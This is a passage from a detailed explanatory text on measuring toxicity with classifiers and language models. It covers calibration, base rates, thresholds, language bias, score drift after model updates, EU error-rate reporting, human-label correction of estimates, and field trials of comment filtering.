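The classifier is equally good in both columns. In the second, harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1, so the 5 per cent of harmless texts it flags far outnumber the 80 per cent of toxic texts it flags. For even half the flags to be right, the team would have to cut the share of harmless texts flagged from 5 to 0.8 per cent without missing more toxic ones.

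The same arithmetic applies to a single score. If a score s is calibrated on an even split, and a share b of a site's comments is toxic, then

chance that the comment is toxic = sb ÷ (sb + (1 − s)(1 − b))

Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities on a balanced set, where half the comments are toxic. On a site where 1 per cent of comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.7 has only about a 0.02 chance of being toxic, and a comment must score 0.99 to have an even chance. These figures assume that the site's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in the balanced set, which they may not.

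It is safer to measure how a classifier's scores relate to people's judgments. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) did this in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, using tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They took 1,000 tweets, 50 from each of 20 equal bands of Perspective's scale, and had five trained annotators judge each one without seeing its score. They then fitted a rising curve that converts a score into the chance that most annotators would call the tweet toxic. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a chance of only 0.2.

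Researchers tested a curve for correcting Perspective's scores on tweets that hadn't been used to fit it. They measured the results with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not). The raw scores got 0.25, the same as answering 0.5 every time, and the corrected scores got 0.06. The correction doesn't change the order of the tweets, so it can't fix a classifier that ranks them badly. It also depends on the annotators' judgments, which differed widely. One annotator called 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, and another called 103 toxic.

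Newer models need the same check. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested an unnamed, inexpensive commercial model on 142,658 news comments. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49 per cent of raters had called it toxic. Yadav also ran 14 leading language models on 56 of the comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked them slightly better than GPT-5.5, but its probabilities were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.05 for GPT-5.5. The exact figures are unreliable with so few comments, but they illustrate that a model can rank comments well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities.

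### A day on Twitter

Researchers usually test detectors on collections that contain far more abuse than real traffic does. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a more realistic test, built from the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. It contains a random sample of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and on average 0.7 per cent were hateful.

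The researchers compared detectors by *average precision*, which summarises the share of correct flags across all levels of recall. A detector that ranked tweets at random would score about the base rate. Averaged over all detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2 per cent on short test sentences written to probe particular abilities, 40 per cent on academic collections and 9.4 per cent on the day of Twitter. Perspective was often the best detector, and the corresponding figures for its identity-attack score in English were 95.1, 58.9 and 10.1 per cent. No threshold brought both precision and recall above 50 per cent for any language or country.

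Hateful tweets were rare, and the detectors also confused them with tweets that were only offensive. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, and such tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones. The academic collections also had the wrong mix of targets, since political hatred was common on Twitter but rare in most of them. Detectors did better where the targets in the collections matched those on the platform, while the number of labelled examples had no significant link with performance.

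Some samples contained few hateful tweets, only 31 in Kenya's case, so the figures for single countries are uncertain. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 540,000 tweets from the same day, came to the same conclusion. It also tested GPT-5.1, which found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many that weren't hateful.

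The same detectors were much more useful for *triage*, deciding what moderators should read first. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent of scores. The researchers simulated moderators who worked down a list ranked by score and early engagement. With the staff that platforms reported, this would have prevented 24.5 per cent of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80 per cent in English would have cost about 1.3 per cent of the company's annual revenue. In such a system, the threshold depends on how much the moderators can read. If they can read 500 comments a day, the threshold is the score of the 500th.

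### A threshold from the costs of mistakes

Many teams pick a threshold by habit. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists the usual thresholds of several open classifiers, all 0.5 or 0.6. It instead sets each threshold so that the share of comments flagged equals the share that is toxic, as the Wikipedia team did to count attacks. This method treats a missed attack and a wrongful removal as equally bad.

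A team that has to act on individual comments can start from what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a comment is toxic. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed toxic comment. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal. The two are equal at

p = cost of a wrongful removal ÷ (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a miss)

and above that point removal is cheaper. Suppose that Samira's editors put the cost of a miss at 10 and the cost of a wrongful removal at 5. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

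Yadav adds a third option, sending the comment to a moderator. Suppose review carries a fixed loss of 1 and the moderator always decides correctly. Review is then better than leaving the comment up when 10p is more than 1, and better than removing it when 5(1 − p) is more than 1. The editors should therefore leave up comments with a p below 0.1, remove those above 0.8 and review the rest. Hartmann and colleagues describe this mix of automatic decisions and human review as one of three common arrangements. In the others, a person sees the score for every decision, or a rule deletes comments with no person involved.

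These cut-offs apply to probabilities. If 1 per cent of the newspaper's comments are toxic and its tool was calibrated on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 correspond to scores of about 0.92 and 0.997. An editor who entered 0.1 and 0.8 as the score thresholds would send moderators comments with as little as a 0.1 per cent chance of being toxic, and would delete comments with as little as a 4 per cent chance.

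The formula also depends on what p measures. If p is the share of raters who object, the threshold minimises the loss from going against the raters. Yadav warns that a p of 0.5 then means a split over values, not an even chance of a mistake. To minimise harm, the editors would need p to be the chance that a comment makes someone afraid. The reply about Mill Lane scored 0.2, which is inside the editors' band for human review, but the score is not the chance that Samira is afraid.

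The comments where a mistake would be most serious aren't always the ones that raters disagree about. In Yadav's tests, the commercial model's uncertainty about its main answer predicted serious mistakes better than its uncertainty across six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat. But uncertainty about the main answer was no better than chance at finding the comments that raters disagreed about most, and uncertainty across the six questions found those much more often. A newspaper that wants a second opinion on contested comments may therefore need a different rule from one that wants to avoid serious mistakes.

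Researchers who only want to count abuse can avoid a threshold by adding up calibrated probabilities. Fifty tweets that each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic count as ten toxic tweets. Vidgen and colleagues show that the choice of threshold can change the results for a small sample. Ivan Lewis, a candidate in their study, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7. The choice also changed the apparent timing of the attacks on him.

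### The same threshold in different languages

A single threshold treats people equally only if a score means the same thing for all of them. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that unequal calibration is itself unfair, because the same score then carries a different chance of error for different groups. Besides the bias against African American English, unequal calibration affects scores for reclaimed slurs. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared Perspective's identity-attack score with the share of annotators who called a post hate speech, and found that the gap between the two differed from slur to slur.

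The language of a text can affect its toxicity score, and German is the clearest case. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that tweets from German-speaking countries had a median score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for tweets from other European countries. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder on Twitter, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. Translation may have softened some insults, but Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English. Summaries of German Wikipedia articles, which are unlikely to be abusive, also scored higher than the English ones.

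A site using the threshold of 0.7 that Perspective recommended at the time would have removed about ten times as many of the tweets in German as in English translation. The researchers couldn't inspect the model to find the cause, but a handful of exact scores accounted for more than 10 per cent of all German results, which suggests a technical fault rather than a real difference in tone. In a smaller check, *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 toxic English sentences into five languages, and the German and Portuguese versions scored higher on average. Studies that used Perspective to compare countries may therefore have reported Germans as more toxic because of a fault in the tool.

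A separate threshold for German could correct much of this, if a team labelled enough German comments to find it. It would not help with words that were rare in a model's training data. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, gave Perspective the same short sentence with a strong English insult and with its Hindi equivalent. The sentence scored 0.97 with the English insult and 0.10 with the Hindi one. The rest of the sentence was in English, so this did not test Perspective's Hindi model, but many Indians mix the two languages this way online.

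The same study found that "You are a Tamilian!" (a person from a people of southern India) scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. Any threshold low enough to catch the Hindi insult would also flag both harmless sentences. Indian users would see abuse left up and ordinary remarks about themselves taken down, and the remedy is better training data.

A classifier with the same error rates in every country would still treat people differently, because hateful tweets are more common in some countries than in others. In Tonneau and colleagues' samples, 1.7 per cent of Indian tweets were hateful and 0.2 per cent of Kenyan ones. If the classifier in the first table worked equally well in both countries, about 22 per cent of its flags would be correct in India and 3 per cent in Kenya. If a platform deleted flagged tweets automatically, a larger share of its deletions would be mistakes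 in Kenya than in India.

### Scores that change after publication

A threshold can also become outdated when the company that runs the classifier retrains it. Companies have good reasons to retrain, since slurs change and Jigsaw needed a new model to correct its scores for "gay". But Perspective users could not keep using an old version, and although Jigsaw ran an announcement group, it said that it could not notify users of every update.

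Researchers use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings, to test whether language models continue them abusively. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) scored the same openings again in February 2023 and found that the number above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a drop of 49 per cent, though the two counts give 46 per cent. About 10,000 openings had fallen below the 0.5 threshold, and 232 had risen above it.

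Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw normalised its scores mainly to keep a threshold of 0.8 useful from one model to the next. Normalisation evidently didn't keep scores stable on this collection. Its creators had chosen 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, but in 2023 only 5,228 sentences scored that high. The later scores may well be more accurate, but nobody can tell from the scores alone.

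Updates to Perspective distort any comparison between old and new results. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 language models partly by how often Perspective called their output toxic, and it kept each model's score from the day of testing. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved output together in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxicity figure changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. An OpenAI model called text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic. In a summary of the study under the same title, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's figure for its worst replies to toxic openings fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although the replies were the same. A developer who tested a new model in 2023 and compared it with GPT-3's published figure could have mistaken the effect of the update for an improvement in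 the model.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old and new text together. For any other tool, a team that wants its result to be repeatable should keep the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact text submitted | Cleaning or shortening a comment can change its score |
| The tool, the type of score, the language setting and the date | The same name can cover several models |
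| The model version, or a saved copy of an open model | Only an unchanged model can repeat a measurement |
| The raw scores | Others can then try a different threshold |
| The threshold, and what happens to a score exactly on it | Two teams can count the same scores differently |
| The full instructions and settings, if a language model did the scoring | A change of wording can change the answer |
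| The labelled sample used for calibration, its base rate and its raters | They determine what a score means on this site |

The table includes a row for scores exactly on the threshold because the paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its published code does not. Pozzobon and colleagues also advise benchmark maintainers to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the older results need rescoring too. A newspaper could rescore a few hundred old comments every month to catch an unannounced update to the classifier before readers notice.

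### The error rates that European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act requires online service providers that moderate content, except small businesses, to report on their moderation at least once a year. Providers must describe any automated tools they use, state the tools' exact purposes and safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the very largest platforms to report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal a fault like the one in Perspective's German scores.

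The Act itself gives no formula for an error rate, and there are several reasonable ones. Applied to the earlier classifier, on a site where 1 per cent of 100,000 comments are toxic and every flagged comment comes down, they give very different results:

| What the platform could report | Result |
|---|---|
| Mistakes as a share of all comments | 5% |
| Share of harmless comments removed | 5% |
| Share of toxic comments missed | 20% |
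| Share of removals that were wrong | 86% |
| Share of removals reversed on appeal, if one wronged writer in ten appeals and wins | 9% |

All five are true of the same classifier. A company that wants to look careful can choose the first or the last, and a reader can't work out the others without the base rate. Tonneau and colleagues note that platforms' transparency reports have tended to omit detailed performance figures or present them misleadingly. In its last such report before its sale in 2022, Twitter presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. Yet 80 per cent of the hateful tweets in the 2026 study were still online after five months, and Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than others.

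Appeals are a particularly poor basis for an error rate because they don't cover abuse that stayed up, and many people whose comments are removed never appeal. The figures are also based on the platform's own rules, so leaving up a comment that frightens someone without breaking a rule counts as a correct decision. Leaving up the reply to Samira, for example, would raise the newspaper's measured accuracy.

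To estimate what it misses, a platform has to pay people to read comments the classifier let through. In the example, 200 of the 94,250 comments left up are toxic, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would find more, but the platform would then have to weight the results to match its real traffic. The sample would also need to include some low-scoring comments, since an insult the model wasn't trained on may score 0.10.

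## Using a language model in place of raters or a classifier

Samira's newspaper can no longer sign up for Perspective, because Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February 2026. It has four kinds of replacement to choose from:

| Replacement | Definition it carries | Who can change the definition | Can a user fix the version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open classifier, such as Detoxify | Jigsaw's, through the labels used in training | Anyone who retrains it on new labels | Yes, by keeping a copy |
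| Hosted moderation service, such as OpenAI's | The company's list of categories | The company | Only while the company keeps a dated version running |
| Guard model that takes a written policy | The policy, as the model applies it | Whoever writes the policy | Yes, by keeping the model and the policy |
| General language model given the raters' question | The question, as the model applies it | Whoever writes the question | Yes for a downloaded model; otherwise only while the company offers it |

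### What each replacement measures

Detoxify is free to download, and a copy will give the same scores in ten years. But its training labels are about rudeness, so the newspaper couldn't use it to ask about fear without collecting new labels and retraining it. Hartmann and colleagues add that it covers seven languages and that, according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

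*Moderation*, the guide to OpenAI's free hosted service, defines thirteen categories, including hate, harassment and self-harm, but the service does not measure toxicity as such. The guide defines harassment as content that expresses or promotes "harassing language towards any target", which is nearly circular. Threatening harassment must also include violence or serious harm, and the remark about Samira's cold walk home includes neither. The guide warns that users who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate as OpenAI keeps upgrading the model.

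Hartmann and colleagues criticise the service for offering only a name that always points to the latest model. However, OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, also lists a version dated 26 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), that version's average precision was 0.83 for harassment but 0.64 for threatening harassment, the lowest of the thirteen categories. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so the figure doesn't prove the model is especially bad at recognising threats.

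A *guard model* is a language model that judges whether a text breaks a written safety policy. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a policy, and its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "Yes" rather than "No". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two downloadable models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a much smaller model that takes the policy as a plain question and runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. The newspaper could use its question about fear with any of these models and revise the wording the same afternoon.

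An editable definition is useful only if the model applies it. When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed slurs are not violations, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to lower scores overall, not to the model distinguishing the two uses better. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labelled every post as reclaimed would have reached an F1 of about 0.74. Two of the general models, Llama 3 and WildChat, did worse with the added definitions.

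The fourth option is to ask a general language model the question that human raters would get. This may differ little from using a guard model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores on two public tests of 0.83 and 0.79 for the larger guard model, and 0.80 and 0.81 for the general model gpt-5-thinking.

### How well language models agree with raters

On many tests, language models predict human labels much better than Perspective did. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025), students labeled about 11,500 texts as toxic or not, under a definition covering hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. On the 982 texts held back for testing, Perspective reached an F1 of 0.59, below the 0.64 that flagging every text would have scored. Four language models given no training examples scored between 0.76 and 0.78.

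Two much older and smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, did just as well after training on the students' labels (0.78 and 0.79). OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat its guard models. The main advantage of a language model is therefore that a team can start without labels. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help in the TRuST tests, and it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 from 0.77 to 0.70.

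Language models are accurate enough for some measurements. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out to compare Reddit communities devoted to fighting over AI with communities that discuss it generally. They gave eight language models Perspective's definition of toxicity, with extra rules for borderline cases, and checked the answers against 766 posts that three researchers had labelled. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a kappa of 0.72, within the range of 0.60 to 0.83 between pairs of the researchers on the more heated posts. The weakest reached only 0.45, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. GPT-5-mini found 98 per cent of the toxic posts, but half the posts it flagged were not toxic.

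GPT-5.4-mini then labelled about 336,000 posts and flagged 30.0 per cent of those in the warring communities and 4.4 per cent of those in the others. False alarms can't explain a gap that large, because the model wrongly flagged about 33 of the 766 posts. Even if all 33 came from the warring communities, it would have flagged only about 12 per cent of the harmless posts there.

### The word "you"

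This method is much less reliable for measuring smaller differences. *"You" Is Not Toxic* examines the common belief that online discussions grow more toxic as replies pile up. Its main data are 1.25 million comments from news sites, arranged in their original threads. Crowd raters had judged each comment on its own. The study counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, and 7.6 per cent of the comments met that threshold.

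The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the raters' question, with the same definitions and the same four possible answers. Haiku flagged 22 per cent of the comments. Its false positives depended heavily on how often a comment contained "you" or a related word such as "your":

| Share of non-toxic comments flagged by | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12% | 51% |
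| Claude Sonnet (on a 5 per cent sample) | 17% | 52% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| One crowd rater, checked against the others | 6% | 10% |

For example, Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Even among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting, Haiku's false positive rate rose from 8 to 43 per cent with the use of "you". Rudeness that most raters didn't mark is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, which also held among comments of similar length.

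This bias produces a false finding because people address each other more as a conversation goes on. Among the non-toxic comments, 23 per cent of those that opened a thread contained a "you", compared with 61 per cent of those at least six replies down. Haiku therefore flagged more harmless comments deeper in the threads. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels. When the researchers compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's excess over the raters disappeared.

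That comparison can't show that the word itself is responsible, because "you" often comes with a question or a disagreement. The researchers took a 5 per cent sample of the articles and changed "you" to "they" in all 24,116 comments that contained it. In this sample, Haiku's slope exceeded the raters' by 1.23 points per level before the change and by 0.40 after it. Changing "they" to "you" in clearly harmless replies raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8 to 14.6 per cent. No person judged the rewritten comments, and a jibe may be milder when it is aimed at someone absent, so part of the drop in slope may be justified.

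Showing Haiku the parent comment, the one that a reply answers, increased the excess among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the parent makes clear why the writer says "you". For 9,903 of the replies, an earlier team had collected labels from human raters who saw the parent. Those labels fell by 0.13 points per level, while Haiku's rose by 1.92. Rewriting was also less effective when the parent was shown. Among replies where either comment addressed somebody, changing the pronouns in both removed only a quarter of the excess. Haiku's labels evidently also depend on something else about two people arguing, but the study doesn't establish what.

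Better instructions and longer reasoning didn't solve the problem either. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the excess by 0.26 points, and letting it reason at length increased it by 0.83.

The researchers also compared seven language models, with each set to flag the same share of comments as the crowd did, so that flagging too many couldn't explain their errors. All seven flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. All except Google's Gemma still exaggerated the trend with depth, by 0.18 to 0.49 points per level. Detoxify showed almost no trend with depth. Haiku's bias also appeared on Reddit, on Wikipedia's discussion pages and on the social network Gab, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. The only commercial models in the study were Anthropic's, so the results don't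 show how far other companies' leading models share the problem.

### Why overall agreement does not reveal the error

A team would normally check a language model by comparing its answers with a few hundred human labels. This check can miss errors that are concentrated in one kind of comment. Suppose that a site has as many replies as opening comments, and that raters would call 8 per cent of each toxic. Two models both catch 80 per cent of the toxic comments and wrongly flag 15 per cent of the harmless ones overall. Model B's rate is 15 per cent for both opening comments and replies, but model A wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless opening comments and 20 per cent of harmless replies.

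| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured toxicity of opening comments | 15.6% | 20.2% |
| Measured toxicity of replies | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Answers that match the raters' | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.38 |

For model A's replies, the measured rate is 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.20, or 24.8 per cent. These replies show a rise of 9.2 points that doesn't exist, while model B's correctly show no rise. Yet the two models have the same accuracy, precision, recall and kappa, because these measures count mistakes regardless of where they occur.

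Errors that are equally common everywhere can only shrink a real difference. If the share of toxic replies rose from 8 to 12 per cent, model B's labels would show a rise of 2.6 points instead of 4. Errors can create or reverse a trend only if their frequency varies across the data, as Haiku's did with depth. It could also vary over time, if a new slang word spread, or between two newspapers whose readers write differently. The raters' labels put 74 pairs of news sites in a clear order, and Haiku's labels reversed 16 of them.

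High agreement with the raters gives only partial protection against a distorted trend. The study proves that a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the raters could show a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. In practice, higher agreement usually went with smaller distortions, and no classifier with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend. But on the news comments the language models had kappas of only 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single rater. Among the seven models whose flag rate matched the crowd's, the two that agreed best with the raters distorted the trend most.

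The textbook correction for known error rates makes a false difference larger. To undo the shrinking, it subtracts the share of harmless comments flagged from the share of toxic ones caught, then divides the measured difference by the result. For model A, this turns a false rise of 9.2 points into 9.2 ÷ 0.65, or 14.2. It turned Haiku's rise of 0.93 points per level into 2.02.

Repeating the analysis on only the comments that people have labelled harmless is a more useful check, because any trend in the flags there comes from false positives. Haiku's flags on these comments rose by 1.02 points per level, while a single rater's rose by 0.01.

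### Correcting the estimate with human labels

To get a trustworthy figure, a team can combine the model's answers for every comment with human labels for some of them:

1. Decide what to estimate, such as the difference in toxicity between opening comments and replies.
2. Run the model on every comment and convert each answer into a prediction, the chance that raters would call the comment toxic.
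3. Give every comment a known chance of selection, never zero, and draw a sample.
4. Have people label the sample.
5. For each labelled comment, subtract the prediction from the human label (1 for toxic, 0 for not) and divide by its chance of selection.
6. Add these corrections to the sum of all the predictions, and report the result with its margin of error.

As a formula:

estimated number of toxic comments = sum of all predictions + sum over the sample of (label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

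Dividing by a labelled comment's chance of selection makes it represent other comments like it. For example, a comment with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 comments.

Suppose the site has 10,000 opening comments and 10,000 replies, and the team uses model A's flags directly as predictions of 1 or 0. It has people label 500 of each, or 5 per cent. In a typical sample of replies, the model misses 8 toxic comments and wrongly flags 92 harmless ones, so the correction for all replies is (8 − 92) ÷ 0.05, or −1,680. This reduces the model's 2,480 flags to an estimated 800 toxic replies. For opening comments, the correction is (8 − 46) ÷ 0.05, or −760, which reduces 1,560 flags to 800. The estimated rate is then 8 per cent in both groups, without the false rise.

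With raw flags, however, the margin of error for replies would be about 3.6 percentage points, wider than the 2.4 from 500 human labels alone. The margin would fall to about 2.2 if the team instead predicted 0.26 for each flagged reply and 0.02 for each of the rest, which are the shares that raters would call toxic. A model this inaccurate therefore saves few human labels, so a team should compare the margins with and without a model before deciding to use one.

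The study's own method, Threadsafe, saves more by choosing the sample carefully. The team first collects a tenth of the labels and uses them to learn which comments are hard to predict. It then collects the rest in four rounds, concentrating on comments that are hard to predict and carry most weight in the result, such as those far from the average depth. The trend estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the team knows each comment's chance of being selected.

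In simulations on the news comments, 1,000 human labels gave a typical margin of 0.54 points per level, which was enough to rule out Haiku's rise. Even 8,000 labels, with a margin of 0.16, were not enough to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no change. Some questions need more labels. To learn whether toxic comments draw toxic replies, people must label both the comment and the reply in each pair. Detecting a model's error on the news comments usually took at least 8,000 labels, and sometimes 16,000 were not enough.

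### What the correction cannot repair

The correction gives an estimate for a whole collection but doesn't fix the flags on individual comments, so a moderator who uses Haiku to sort a queue will still find too many harmless replies near the top.

The result also depends on how the team collects its human labels. A reply to a toxic comment was 1.63 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one when the labels came from one rater per comment, and 2.39 times as likely when they combined all the raters' votes. Each figure is correct for its own set of labels, so a team has to choose how many raters to use, and what to show them, before it can say what it is estimating.

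Most importantly, the method makes the scores match the human labels on average, so any gap between those labels and harm remains. It can even discard a correct warning. Suppose the newspaper gives a guard model the whole thread and its question about fear, and the model flags the remark about Samira's walk home. If the raters see only the remark and call it friendly, the correction treats the flag as a false positive and subtracts it. Giving the raters the same thread and question would make this less likely, but they would still be guessing whether Samira was afraid.

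## Testing the score against what happens to people

Finding out whether a toxicity score reflects harm, and not just raters' guesses about it, requires an *outcome test*, a study that changes or records which scored texts people see and then measures what happens to those people. Outcome tests are much rarer than tests against labels, and the large ones have produced some awkward results.

### What an outcome test needs

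Suppose the newspaper finds that commenters who received replies scoring above 0.7 were twice as likely as others to stop posting. The replies may have driven them away. But people who argue about immigration probably get more hostile replies than people who discuss gardening, and they may also tire of the site sooner for other reasons. To separate these explanations, the editors could toss a coin for each commenter and hold back high-scoring replies from those who get heads. The two groups would then differ only by chance in everything except the replies, so a clear difference between them later would be evidence of what the replies do.

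The team also has to decide in advance which harms to measure. If it compares two groups on twenty outcomes, it can expect about one "significant" difference by luck alone. Many researchers therefore *preregister* a study by publishing the planned outcomes and analysis before they see the results. The team must also measure effects on the people who are harmed, because a survey of readers can't show what a comment did to the person it attacked.

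Ideally, a second comparison group has the same amount of other content removed. Any filter shortens a feed and leaves gaps in conversations, and people may react to that rather than to the absence of abuse. The study must also last long enough for the harm to develop or fade. Samira avoided her usual route home for several weeks, which a questionnaire on the day of the reply would not have recorded.

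The last requirement is enough people. Researchers often express effects in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each of two equal groups needs about this many people:

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

A study needs 64 people per group to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, about 700 for 0.15, and about 18,000 for 0.03. Measuring the same people before and after reduces these numbers, because much of the variation between people exists before the study starts. Most of the effects researchers have found from filtering toxic text are below 0.2.

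### Less toxic text, less time on the site

Jigsaw's definition includes a prediction that toxic comments are likely to make people leave. If this held for the average reader, hiding such comments should keep people on a site for longer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in the summer of 2022, as reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts aimed at American adults, to install a browser extension on their computers. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. Then, for a random half of them, it hid every Facebook, Twitter and YouTube post and comment with a toxicity score above 0.3 for six weeks. Detoxify produced most of the scores. The extension left no gaps on the page and usually hid the content before anyone could notice.

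The extension hid 6.6 per cent of what the sites tried to show these users and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73 per cent. The users then spent 9 per cent less time on Facebook, a drop of 1.3 minutes a day, and 7 per cent less on YouTube, while their time on Twitter did not clearly change. The number of posts and comments that Facebook served them, including the hidden ones, fell by 23 per cent. They spent 1.8 minutes a day more on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media such as Reddit.

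For ordinary readers, then, text with a high toxicity score seems more likely to hold attention than to drive people away. A few people could still have left because of abuse without changing the averages much, if many others stayed to watch. The comparison feed was also somewhat more toxic than normal, because on Twitter the extension automatically opened the "show more replies" sections, where the platform puts its more toxic replies, for both groups.

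People can spend more time on a site without being better off, since someone may hate seeing a vicious post and still be unable to resist reading the comments below it. The researchers examined this in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who did were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18 per cent, although they earned nothing extra for doing so. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task.

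The answers depended on the kind of toxicity. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post with no swearing than a similar neutral one, though Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. A profane post that wasn't hateful made no significant difference to the price. People found the hateful post less entertaining than its neutral counterpart, and the profane post more entertaining. A filter that treats both as toxic therefore removes posts that many readers enjoy along with posts they dislike.

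Filtering also had a benefit in the field experiment. The average toxicity of what users with the filter wrote fell by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. The researchers describe toxicity as contagious, but part of the explanation may simply be that users couldn't reply angrily to insults they hadn't seen.

### A stronger filter that changed almost nothing

Two much larger trials found no such improvement. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes both, each with 100,000 members of Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join with their real names and home addresses. In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and the company's model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had already read it by then, so views of offensive comments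 fell by only 12 per cent. Eleven other measures, such as visits, posts and reactions, did not change.

The weak filter could explain the first trial's result. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor therefore scored posts and comments with Perspective almost as soon as members wrote them, and hid those scoring 0.70 or more from the newsfeeds of half the participants. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent. Over the next 60 days, these members visited, read and wrote as much as the others, and they wrote no fewer offensive posts or comments. Of thirteen further measures, only the average toxicity of the comments they viewed differed between the groups, falling by 4.8 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent in the control group.

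Grüning and Katsaros conclude that silently hiding text doesn't change behaviour, however much a platform hides. They contrast this with an earlier Facebook study, in which silent filtering also had no effect, but people became less likely to post similar comments after the platform removed theirs and notified them. On this view, people learn from being told they have broken a rule.

But the result may have another explanation. In the trial's control group, offensive posts made up only about 0.06 per cent of the posts that members viewed, or one in roughly 1,700, so removing 95 per cent of them hardly alters a feed. Members also wrote very few offensive comments, about 0.002 each on average. The smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect was 0.02 standard deviations, or about 0.001 comments, which is half that average. The trial could easily have missed a fall of a quarter, so it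 doesn't rule out the contagion found on Facebook and Twitter.

Nextdoor lost no visits or advertising views in the trial, which used a high threshold on a fairly calm site. The trial can't show whether the filter protected anyone, because Nextdoor supplied data on behaviour and nobody asked members how they felt about their neighbours or about walking down their own street.

### Symptoms of anxiety and depression

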